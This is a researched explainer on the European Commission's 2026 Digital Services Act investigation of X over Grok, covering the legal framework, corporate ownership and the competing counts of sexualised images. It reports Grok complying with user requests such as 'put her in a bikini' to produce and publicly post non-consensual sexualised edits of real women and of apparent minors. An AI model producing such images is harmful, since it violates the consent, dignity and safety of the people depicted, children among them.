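# The European Commission's Digital Services Act investigation of X over Grok's sexual deepfakes

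## X, Grok and the duties of very large platforms

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, opened a formal investigation into the social network X over Grok, an AI tool built into X that answers questions and makes images. Around the turn of the year, users had used Grok on a large scale to make sexualised images from photographs of real women and of people who appeared to be minors. Many of these were sexual deepfakes, which are realistic images, made or altered by AI, that show a real person in a sexual way without consent.

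The legal basis for the investigation is the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation that sets duties for online services and puts the largest under the Commission's direct supervision. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission announced that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions on X in the EU. By early December 2026, the Commission had published neither preliminary findings nor a decision on Grok.

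### The companies behind X and Grok

X, formerly Twitter, is a social media platform that Elon Musk bought in October 2022. Users publish short posts and reply to each other in public, and an algorithm called a recommender system selects and ranks what each user sees. An Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, provides the service in the EU. The company reports an average of 115.1 million monthly users there, according to the European Commission's list of the services it supervises, last updated on 6 November 2026.

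Musk founded xAI, the company that makes Grok, in March 2023, and it released Grok that November. X and xAI were sister companies under Musk until 28 March 2025, when xAI bought X Corp., the American company that owns X, in an all-share deal that valued X at $33 billion and xAI at $80 billion. xAI was therefore X's parent company when the Commission opened its case.

A week later, on 2 February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) called the deal massive and unconventional. The $1.25 trillion is the combined value of the two companies, of which xAI accounted for $250 billion. xAI has since changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, and on 4 October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence", as *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI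 following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported. By late October the company's legal terms used the name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. As of December 2026, SpaceX owns SpaceXSI, which owns X Corp. Documents from the start of the Grok case use the name xAI.

The maximum DSA fine is a share of worldwide annual turnover, so it matters whose turnover counts. Two companies in the group, X Internet and X Holdings, are already asking the EU's General Court to annul a decision of 5 December 2025 that fined X €120 million for unrelated breaches. Musk is personally asking for the same in a separate case. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) gives the case names.

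Common ownership also makes it hard for X to present Grok as an outside supplier's product. News outlets differed on who developed Grok, with the Irish broadcaster RTÉ naming X and the marketing trade site PPC Land naming xAI. But belonging to the same group does not settle whether X and Grok are legally one service, which is an important question in this case.

### Grok on X and standalone Grok

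Grok started as a chatbot for X's paying subscribers and reached the EU on 16 May 2024. Subscribers gained image generation on 14 August 2024 with the release of a new version, Grok-2. Flux, a model by Black Forest Labs, produced the images. On 6 December 2024 X opened Grok to all its users for free, with limits on use. Three days later xAI introduced its own image model, Aurora. From March 2025, users could upload a photograph, describe a change and receive an altered version.

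xAI began testing a separate Grok website and mobile app in Australia in December 2024, and released the app worldwide on 9 January 2025. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, therefore distinguished the standalone service from the chatbot built into X, where it has its own account, @grok.

Grok on X and the standalone Grok app use the same family of models, so they can produce similar images, but Grok on X can create and publish an image in a single step. When someone tags @grok under a public post and asks for an image, Grok replies with a post that other users can see, repost and reply to, and that X's recommender system can show to more people. The standalone app gives the image to the person who asked for it, who may keep it or upload it to X or elsewhere.

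The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to services rather than brands. According to Recital 15, when a company offers several services and only some fall under a given set of rules, the rules apply only to those services. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They guide how courts read the articles but create no duties themselves.) The Commission's list of supervised services has an entry for X but none for Grok.

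Unlike standalone Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT is under the Commission's direct DSA supervision. OpenAI reported EU user numbers for ChatGPT well above the legal threshold in October 2025, and in early February 2026 the Commission still hoped to finish the designation procedure by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first standalone AI service under such supervision, as Brandstätter and Tar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*. The DSA's strictest duties reach standalone Grok only through X, if at all.

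The DSA may reach Grok through Article 34, which requires a very large platform to assess risks that stem from its service "and its related systems". CREATe argued in January 2026 that the DSA's power over the generation of sexual images, as opposed to their spread, depends partly on whether Grok counts as a related system. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) examines the legal and technical ties between X and Grok, which she finds comes in three variants, and argues that Grok is either a related system or part of X. On her view, X should have covered Grok in its risk assessments in either case.

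It seems hard to deny that the @grok account is part of X's service, since it runs inside X and publishes there. The argument is harder to make for the standalone Grok app. The shared owner and model are evidence of a link, but X can reply that a separate app with its own users is a separate service, and recital 15 of the Digital Services Act gives that reply some support. In its announcement, the Commission takes no position on the app. It refers to functions deployed "into" X, which is a safer basis for its case.

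### Layers of duties

Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, explains that the DSA has general rules for online platforms of every size and a special regime for the biggest, which gets most of the attention. In total, the DSA has five sets of duties, which mostly build on each other.

| Who carries the duties | Examples |
|---|---|
| All intermediary services, including internet access providers | A contact point for authorities; clear terms of use |
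| Hosting services, which store what users supply | A channel for reporting illegal content; reasons for each removal |
| Online platforms, which also spread that material to the public | Complaint handling; protection of minors; labels on advertising |
| Online marketplaces | Identity checks on traders |
| Very large platforms and search engines | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; independent audits |

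X is an online platform because it is a social network that stores posts and spreads them to the public. Spreading to the public means making something available to a potentially unlimited number of people, so private messages are not included. The last row of the table also applies to X because of its size.

The threshold for that row is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The duties apply only after the Commission names a service in a formal decision, known as designation. Platforms had to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023. The first round of designations, in the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023) announcement of 25 April 2023, covered 17 platforms and two search engines, including X, then called Twitter. X had 112 million monthly users in the EU at the time, according to Lacourt (2024), in *European Commission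 opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. The strictest duties began to apply to this first group in August 2023, and the DSA applied in full to everyone else from February 2024.

The companies report their own user figures, and the Commission reserves the right to question how they count. The Commission can also withdraw a designation, as it did for the pornography site Stripchat in May 2025. Neither point helps X much, because its own latest figure is more than two and a half times the threshold. X was also under these duties well before Grok could generate images, so it cannot argue that the rules came after the product.

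The special regime focuses on systemic risks. These are harms listed in the DSA, such as gender-based violence or the spread of illegal content, that stem from how a very large platform is designed, run or used. X must assess these risks every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

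### What counts as illegal, and what counts as a breach

The DSA defines illegal content by reference to other law rather than listing forbidden images. Content is illegal if it breaks EU law or a member state's law that complies with EU law. Recital 12 gives examples, two of which bear directly on Grok: images depicting child sexual abuse and the unlawful sharing of private images without consent. Because the second example covers only "unlawful" sharing, someone still has to identify the law that the sharing breaks.

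The legal status of Grok's images therefore varies. Vergnolle calls child sexual abuse material (CSAM) the content whose illegality "is least in doubt". CSAM is sexual imagery of minors, which can include synthetic images, and it is illegal under EU and national law. An edited picture of an adult in a bikini is harder to classify. Even if it is humiliating and made without consent, its legality may depend on the country and on exactly what it shows. Any count of "sexualised images" thus includes material with different legal status.

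The Commission's announcement lists the spread of illegal content as a risk, along with negative effects in relation to gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. An image that is lawful in a particular country can still count towards the last two, so the Commission does not have to decide whether every image is illegal.

Under the DSA's special regime, X must take reasonable and effective measures to manage risk. A single illegal image does not prove that it failed to do so, because a platform with 115 million users will carry some illegal posts however careful it is. Margrethe Vestager, a former competition commissioner, and two co-authors made the same point about the DSA in general in January 2026. According to PPC Land's summary, they argued that risk assessment is about the structural design of platforms rather than individual pieces of content.

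If X had to assess Grok's risks before launch and did not, it would have breached its duties even if nobody had ever used Grok to make an illegal picture. The images still matter as evidence of how large the risk was, whether X could have foreseen it, and whether its safeguards worked.

Individual images do have consequences elsewhere in the DSA. The act shields a hosting service from liability for what its users post, as long as the service acts quickly once it has actual knowledge that something is illegal. Knowing in a general way that the service hosts illegal material does not remove this protection (recital 22). But the protection does not cover information that comes from the provider itself (recital 18), and it is unclear whether Grok's images do, because a user writes the request and the company's own tool produces the picture. The question matters for victims who sue, and the courts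 and other laws would settle it, but the Commission's case can go ahead without an answer.

### Who supervises X

Under the DSA, the country where a company has its main EU establishment ordinarily supervises it through a national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator. For very large platforms, however, the Commission alone enforces the duties on systemic risk and shares responsibility for the more general duties with the home country. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the Commission's role as "exclusive or primary".

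Without the special arrangement, Ireland's national authority would be policing the systemic risks of most of the large platforms in Europe. Of the 28 services currently designated on the Commission's list, 17 have Ireland as their home country, including X and the services of Google, Meta and TikTok.

All the breaches the Commission suspects in the Grok case concern Articles 34, 35 and 42, which belong to the DSA's special regime for very large platforms, so Ireland could not have brought this case by itself. Once the Commission opened proceedings, national authorities also lost their power to enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches.

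Ireland's coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán (Irish for "Media Commission"), a broadcasting and online media regulator established in March 2023. In early January 2026, as complaints about Grok mounted, it said that it was in contact with the European Commission, and that the Commission was responsible for overseeing how very large platforms assess and mitigate such risks. It encouraged people to report images to the platform, the police, the Irish hotline for illegal content and Coimisiún na Meán itself. It then helped the Commission prepare the investigation and remains formally associated with it under Article 66(3), according to the Commission's press release as reprinted by the trade site IT-Online. People elsewhere in the EU can complain about a DSA breach to the coordinator in their own country.

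Henna Virkkunen of Finland, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, is the politician responsible for DSA enforcement. She speaks for the Commission on the subject and answers questions about it from members of the European Parliament. However, the Commission as an institution would make any finding that X broke the law, and X could challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

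## What Grok's image editing produced, and how it was counted

By late December 2025, an X user could alter a stranger's photograph in two ways. The older way was to reply to the post with the photo, tag @grok and type a short request such as "put her in a bikini". The @grok account then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where anyone could see it.

The newer way to edit images with Grok was an "Edit Image" button. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), a user hovered over any image on X, clicked the button in the corner and typed the change into a box, and Grok returned the result in seconds. X turned the button on by default, did not tell people when someone edited their pictures, and gave them no way to opt out.

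According to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025), X's mobile app had offered Grok image editing since at least April 2025, in a menu that appeared only when a user pressed and held an image. In December, the edit button appeared on the web version of X and became easy to notice. Users were complaining about it on 24 December, and Musk advertised it on 25 December.

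The affair is often dated from 29 December, a date that comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online hate and disinformation, began its count that day because the feature had then "exploded in popularity". The feature had launched a few days earlier, and the difference could matter under a law that covers what a platform did before deployment.

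### What a public reply changes

"Nudifier" programs, which digitally undress people in photographs, existed long before Grok could edit images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) breaks the older practice into four steps. The user had to find a capable tool, obtain and upload a picture of the target, generate the new image in private, and distribute it elsewhere. Each step took some effort or money, and the user could stop before the last one. On X, the tool and the photographs were already in one place, and generating the image also published it.

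The images also usually appeared under someone else's post. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris-based non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person who tagged Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every use of Grok, including fact-checking, but at least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images.

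The person in the photograph therefore often finds out, and so do their followers. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) describes what happened to Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a photo of herself with her cat on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but the pictures were soon circulating on X. When she protested, copycats asked for more explicit versions. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reports similar treatment of Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. Her public criticism brought more abuse, and users had Grok make sexualised images of her as a 14-year-old.

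Public requests are also easy to copy. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, found in *Grok'd* that more than half of the abusive requests it collected used similar or repeated wording. This suggests that users were copying requests they had seen work, although many people are also likely to think of the same simple request independently.

### From the first cases to the surge

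The first reports date from May 2025. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed that users were replying to women's photos with the request "remove her clothes". In *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X*, Maiberg (2025) reported on 6 May that Grok answered in the thread with an image of the woman in a bikini or lingerie, or sometimes with a link to a chat where it would make the image. According to Newcombe, writing for the technology site Gizmodo, Grok refused requests for full nudity, and the practice seems to have first become popular in Kenya.

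After the press coverage, Grok began refusing such requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. So by the end of May, X had public evidence of the misuse, and someone at X or xAI had evidently found a way to block at least its most obvious form. It is therefore hard to argue that what happened in December was unforeseeable.

In August, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on standalone Grok. That month, a group of civil society organisations issued a further warning about xAI's image generator. In a letter quoted by Reuters, they wrote that the company was one small step from unleashing "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog that signed the letter, later told Reuters that this was basically what had happened.

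AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that requests to undress people escalated throughout December. On 28 December the @grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls aged roughly 12 to 16. The post is weak evidence of what the company knew or thought because a chatbot generated the text, though some coverage treated it as an admission.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the *New York Times*, reported that interest then rose sharply. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. Musk's post probably contributed, but the new button and the press coverage came in the same days, and nobody has separated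 the effects of the three. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. The surge ended on 8 or 9 January, when X limited image generation in @grok's replies to paying users.

### Early counts

Reuters made the first count by hand on 2 January, reviewing ten minutes of public requests to Grok at midday on the US east coast. It found 102 attempts to put people, mostly young women, in bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, for instance by showing a woman in underwear but going no further. At least 27% of the attempts therefore succeeded fully or partly. This is one of the few early counts that covered both requests and results. Ten minutes is too short a sample to give a daily total, and most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so a later search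 would have missed them.

Copyleaks, which detects AI-generated material, estimated on 31 December that about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute was appearing in the stream it observed, according to the newsletter Indicator. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and later figures were more than a hundred times higher.

CIR found 1,641 requests for Grok to make images in one hour on 7 January. About 72% concerned women, and 98% of those were sexualised. CIR searched by keyword, so these percentages describe only the kind of request it searched for, not how people used Grok in general. It also counted requests rather than images, and Grok may have refused some of them.

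The most quoted hourly rate comes from Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh analysed the images @grok posted over 24 hours in early January and identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* gives her figure for 7 January as more than 7,700 an hour.

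Bouchaud had meanwhile collected 20,000 images that @grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, at the request of 8,500 users, and used a Google AI model to describe each one. According to these descriptions, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Only 6% showed public figures the model recognised, so most of the people in the images were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

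### Working through the CCDH estimate

The best-known estimate, which CCDH published on 22 January, is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appear to depict children. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made and posted on X from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. To find images of children, CCDH used an AI-assisted process and then reviewed images by hand to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. That left 101 images, or 0.5% of the sample.

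With a total of about 4.62 million images, each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. Multiplying the sample counts of 12,995 and 101 by 231 gives about 3.0 million and 23,300. CCDH's table lists 3,002,712 and 23,338, which is more precise than the method allows.

A second random sample of 20,000 would not have contained exactly 101 images of apparent children. For a rare item like this, the standard error of the count is close to its square root, which here is about 10. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side:

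- in the sample, 101 ± 20, or about 81 to 121 images;
- on X as a whole, 81 × 231 to 121 × 231, or about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

The same calculation for all sexualised images gives a much narrower interval in relative terms, from 2.97 to 3.03 million.

These intervals cover only chance variation in which images were sampled. They are valid only if the sample was random and CCDH classified every image correctly. For the 3 million, classification is the larger source of error. CCDH reports that its tool had an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are sexualised) and recall (the share of sexualised images that are flagged). If precision and recall were both 95%, the wrongly flagged and missed images would cancel out and the total would stay at 3 million. But a tool with 90% precision and perfect recall would also score about 95%, and the true total would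 then be about 2.7 million. With the two values reversed, it would be about 3.3 million.

The figure for children depends on how old the people in the images look. The manual check should have removed most images of adults, but it could not recover any images of children that the AI-assisted process had missed. The figure is also a count of images, not children. In Bouchaud's collection, several users altered the same teenager's picture under a single post, so 23,000 images could show far fewer than 23,000 children.

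CCDH's broad definition of "sexualised" includes photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach photo would count.

### Do the other counts support it?

CCDH's work is worth checking because the group campaigns against the companies it studies. Its head, Imran Ahmed, called the images "industrial-scale abuse of women and girls". CCDH also has a long-running dispute with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over how it collected data for research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the lawsuit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Conger and colleagues. *Saturday Rewind* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, imposed sanctions on Ahmed over CCDH's earlier research into hate speech on X. Neither the lawsuit nor the sanctions concerned the Grok estimate.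 X and xAI did not respond to the *New York Times*'s request for comment.

The newspaper's own estimate is the best check. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, a set 26 times larger than CCDH's sample. One AI model picked out images of women, a second judged whether they were sexual, and the journalists checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women. Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, put the total at 4.4 million images over nine days, which would include at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

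By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Those videos were sexual, whereas many of Grok's images showed people in swimwear, so the comparison is more useful for judging scale than severity.

| Count | Images from | What it counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
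| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised photorealistic images of anyone | 65% |
| Oh, as reported by TechSpot | Early January | Sexualised images | 85% |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each researcher counted. In Bouchaud's collection, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so women in minimal attire appeared in 43% of all images, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH included men and used a broader definition, which would tend to raise its share.

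Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the newspaper's total. If 6,700 sexualised images an hour made up 85% of Grok's output, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, whereas the newspaper's total implies an average of about 20,000. Oh's collection probably caught only part of Grok's output, in which case 6,700 an hour is too low and the 85% may not be typical.

There is good evidence that Grok posted millions of sexualised images. Two teams using separate image sets and different methods reached totals of the same order of magnitude, and a third found a similar share of sexualised images.

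CCDH's figure of 23,000 for children has less support. The *New York Times* did not estimate the number of images of children. Bouchaud reported that 2% of the images in the collection, or about 400, showed people in any clothing who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the collection, compared with CCDH's 0.5%, and at that rate the total on X would have been about 7,000. This does not refute CCDH's figure, because the two counts cover different dates and use different definitions, and Bouchaud's collection was not a random sample. But it suggests that "thousands, and possibly more than 20,000" is a safer description than any single number.

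### Images from standalone Grok

All these counts cover what the @grok account posted publicly on X. They exclude pictures that people made with the standalone app or website and kept private.

Researchers know about that material from links that others had archived. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* (2026) describes about 800 images and videos, archived since August 2025, which Bouchaud reviewed. They were far more explicit than the images on X, and almost 10% appeared to show very young people in sexual activity. The collection shows that standalone Grok could produce such material, but the share is weak evidence of how often it did, because people do not archive links at random and may well have saved the most extreme ones.

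The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child sexual abuse material, similarly said that people had used the standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. The most serious material therefore came from the standalone app, which is the service least certain to be covered by the Commission's case.

### Consent, legality and the EU's share

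Nobody knows how many of the 3 million images were made without the consent of the person shown. CCDH did not have the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether Grok had edited a picture of a real woman or invented one, or whether the original picture was already sexualised. Some users also ask Grok to edit photos of themselves.

Consent is hard to establish even when the users' requests are available. Fontana and colleagues studied 50,041 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had made an image. They confirmed 1,526, or about 3%, in which a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had produced it. In 57 of these the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 the user wrote about someone else. The researchers consider the second group likely to be non-consensual but say that the wording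 of a request cannot prove it. Their 3% is not comparable with CCDH's 65%, because they studied conversations from after X's restrictions and left out images that users did not explicitly request as intimate. In the December surge, people mostly summoned Grok under other people's posts. Together with the victims' accounts, this makes it likely that a large share of the edits were non-consensual, though it does not provide a figure for that share.

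The counts also do not measure legality, which depends on the country and the image. Some of the 23,000 images may be illegal child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but CCDH did not assess them against any country's law and took steps to avoid viewing CSAM.

Later accounts often lost these distinctions. CCDH itself refers to images that "appear to depict children" in its text but to images "of children" in its headline. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted the total into one sexualised image of children every 41 seconds, which is correct arithmetic. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* changed this to "child sexual abuse material every 41 seconds", with CCDH as the source. Descriptions of the 3 million images changed too. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) called them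 deepfakes in its headline, and the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, called all of them non-consensual.

The largest gap for the Commission is that every total is worldwide, and none of the researchers estimated how much of it concerned the EU. Most of the posts that mentioned @grok were in English. The next most common languages were Spanish, Portuguese and French, and all of these languages have many speakers outside Europe. CIR tried to locate the 20 accounts that had made the most requests. It found locations for 16, and one of those was in the EU, in Spain. Twenty accounts are too few to generalise from, and heavy users may differ from other users.

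It is also unclear whether the EU's share should be measured by who requested the images, who appeared in them, or who could see them. A user in Canada could alter a photo of a woman in France, and people in Poland could see the result. Because the images were public posts, EU users could see many more of them than they requested.

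## What the Commission said and opened in January 2026

The Commission publicly condemned Grok's images on 5 January 2026, more than two weeks before CCDH published its estimate of 3 million. It then warned X several times, but its only steps that month with legal effect were an order to keep documents and the opening of formal proceedings.

| Date | Who | Statement or step | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
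| 2 January | French ministers | Reported Grok's images to prosecutors and to the media regulator Arcom | Prosecutors could investigate crimes |
| 5 January | Thomas Regnier, Commission spokesperson | Called Grok's output illegal and disgusting | None |
| 8 January | Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 | Binding on X |
| 12 January | Henna Virkkunen, executive vice-president | Told X to fix Grok quickly | None |
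| 12 January | Ursula von der Leyen, Commission president | Said the Commission would act if X did not | None |
| 20 January | Virkkunen | Told the European Parliament that the Commission was examining whether X had broken the DSA | None |
| 26 January | Commission | Opened proceedings on Grok and extended its 2023 case | Allows a decision against X; ends national DSA powers over the same suspected breaches |
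| 26 January | Von der Leyen | Said Europe would not tolerate digital undressing | None |

### Earlier questions to X about generative AI

The Commission began asking X about generative AI before Grok reached the EU. On 14 March 2024 it sent requests for information, which are formal written questions, to X and seven other large services, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information on generative AI and targeted advertising*. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission asked how the companies had assessed and reduced the effects of generative AI on areas including illegal content, gender-based violence, the protection of minors and mental well-being. It gave the viral spread of deepfakes as an example of the risks.

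The Commission sent a second request, to X alone, on 8 May 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024), the request covered X's risk assessment for introducing generative AI tools in the EU, as well as its content moderators. X had cut the number of moderators by almost 20% since its previous report and reduced the EU languages they covered from 11 to 7. X had to answer the questions on moderators and generative AI by 17 May, the day after Grok became available in the EU. The announcement does not name Grok, but the questions about generative AI were very likely about it.

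X therefore knew by spring 2024 that the Commission expected it to assess generative AI for much the same risks the Commission would name in January 2026. X's answers are not public, but they almost certainly did not cover the features later used to make sexual deepfakes, because Grok gained image generation in August 2024 and photo editing in March 2025.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, including that it was "sceptical" that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. Euronews (2025) reported that Poland's digital minister had asked Virkkunen for an investigation and that the Commission was in touch with X. On 19 September the Commission sent X its first known request for information specifically about Grok. The request covered the antisemitic posts among other matters, according to the press release of 26 January 2026, as reprinted by IT-Online.

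Some of X's answers arrived only in the week of 5 January 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. When Commission officials said in January that they had sent X a request about Grok, they probably meant the one from September, because the press release mentions no later one. That request cannot have asked about the images that Grok made in December, which were the public's concern by early January.

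### The French referral and the first condemnation

On 2 January French ministers reported Grok's "manifestly illegal" sexual content on X to prosecutors (Rose, *French ministers report Grok's sex-related content on the X platform to prosecutors*, 2026). They also reported it to Pharos, the French police platform for illegal online content, to have it taken down immediately. They asked Arcom to check whether X had complied with the DSA, in particular its duties to prevent and mitigate risks from illegal content.

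The ministers only referred the matter to bodies that could investigate, although Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced investigation into X over Grok-generated sexist and sexual content* (2026) calls this a government investigation. The Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation, but Arcom had less power to act because only the Commission can enforce the DSA's systemic risk duties against a very large platform. The French complaint about X's risk management could therefore lead to a DSA decision only if the Commission took it up.

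The Commission's first widely reported response came from Regnier, its technology spokesperson, at the midday press briefing on 5 January. He said Grok was offering a "spicy mode" with explicit sexual content, some of it resembling children. "This is not spicy. This is illegal," he said, calling it appalling and disgusting, according to The Record's *EU looking ‘very seriously’ at taking action against X over Grok*.

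These words, which many news outlets repeated, were a spokesperson's remark at a briefing, not a legal finding, and they describe the case imprecisely. "Spicy Mode" was the adult setting that xAI had introduced on standalone Grok in August, whereas the public outcry was mainly about images that the @grok account posted in replies on X. It is also unclear whether Regnier meant that all the sexual content was illegal or only the childlike images.

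Regnier said that the Commission was looking into the matter "very seriously" and that X would remember its fine from December. But he did not say whether the Commission planned to take further action, as Stieffatre noted in *European Commission “takes very seriously” sexual ‘deepfakes’ of minors*.

### Contacts with Ireland

In Ireland, where X has its EU base, John Evans, the digital services commissioner at Coimisiún na Meán, called the matter "very urgent" on the radio. He said the regulator was in constant contact with the Commission and also in touch with the Irish police, according to Newswav's *Fake sexualised images created through X very serious*.

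Niamh Smyth, the Irish minister of state responsible for AI, went further on 8 January, telling the broadcaster RTÉ that AI-generated images of children had broken both Irish and EU law, according to the Law Society Gazette's *CnaM 'engaging with EU' on Grok concerns* (2026). This was a politician's opinion and did not establish that X had breached the DSA.

### The order to keep documents

On the same day, Regnier announced that the Commission had ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026. The order was legally binding under Article 72 of the DSA, which lets the Commission require a platform to retain documents it needs to check compliance.

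The order extended an earlier one about algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The earlier order required X to preserve internal documents about future changes to its recommender system, according to EU Reporter's *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X in the ongoing proceedings*. The period it covered, 17 January to 31 December 2025, ended on the day Musk shared his bikini picture and the surge began, eight days before Regnier announced the extension.

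The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* called the order preventive and said the Commission had not yet opened an investigation, while Politico's Ketrin Jochecová called it an escalation of the ongoing investigation into X's content moderation. Both descriptions are defensible because the 2023 case against X was still open and there was not yet a Grok case.

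The order may prove one of the more useful steps of that month, because a central question in the Grok case is what X did before it deployed Grok's functions, and the best evidence is likely to be internal drafts, test results and staff messages. The order could not recover anything X had already deleted. It expires at the end of December 2026, although the Commission extended the previous order and can presumably extend this one.

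On 9 January the European Commission wrote on Mastodon that it was reviewing X's answers to a "detailed request for information on Grok". By then X had stopped non-paying users from generating images through @grok's replies. Regnier said this change did not end the Commission's investigation, according to Jochecová (2026) in *EU Commission President criticises X over spread of sexualised AI deepfakes*.

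### Warnings from Virkkunen and von der Leyen

Virkkunen's best-known warning was a post on X on Monday 12 January. She wrote that "X now has to fix its AI tool in the EU", and quickly, or the Commission would "not hesitate to put the DSA to its full use". The Russian state news agency TASS quotes the post in *Musk must fix Grok's algorithms, otherwise EU to take action*, although the post refers to an "AI tool" and not, as the headline does, to algorithms.

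The post set no deadline, did not say what would count as a fix, and placed no legal obligation on X. To force X to change Grok before a final decision, the Commission would have needed interim measures, which are temporary orders for urgent cases of serious harm.

Von der Leyen told several European media outlets she was "appalled" that a platform was letting users digitally undress women and children. Agence Europe's *If X doesn't act, we will* dates the interview to the same Monday. She said Europe would not outsource child protection and consent to Silicon Valley, and added, "If they don't act, we will." Her warning was more general than Virkkunen's, which named the law the Commission would use.

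Such statements have no legal force, but they make it politically harder for the Commission to do nothing. On 16 January the Irish Labour Party's *Letter to the Commission X ban* (2026) quoted Virkkunen's warning back to her and welcomed her "clear commitment" to act if X failed to fix the problem.

X announced further restrictions in mid-January. The Commission said it would review them and consider using the full scope of the DSA if they were insufficient, according to European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*.

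Virkkunen gave her fullest account on 20 January, in a European Parliament debate on sexual deepfakes. Her speeches are in a collection published by the German party Partei des Fortschritts. She said the Commission had been "very vocal" that the feature was unacceptable and "needs to be urgently removed", and that X had taken steps to limit such images in the EU as a result. Pascarella (2026), in *Deepfakes on X*, reports her as saying that the Commission had asked X to remove the feature. Her own words describe public pressure, and neither version describes a legal order.

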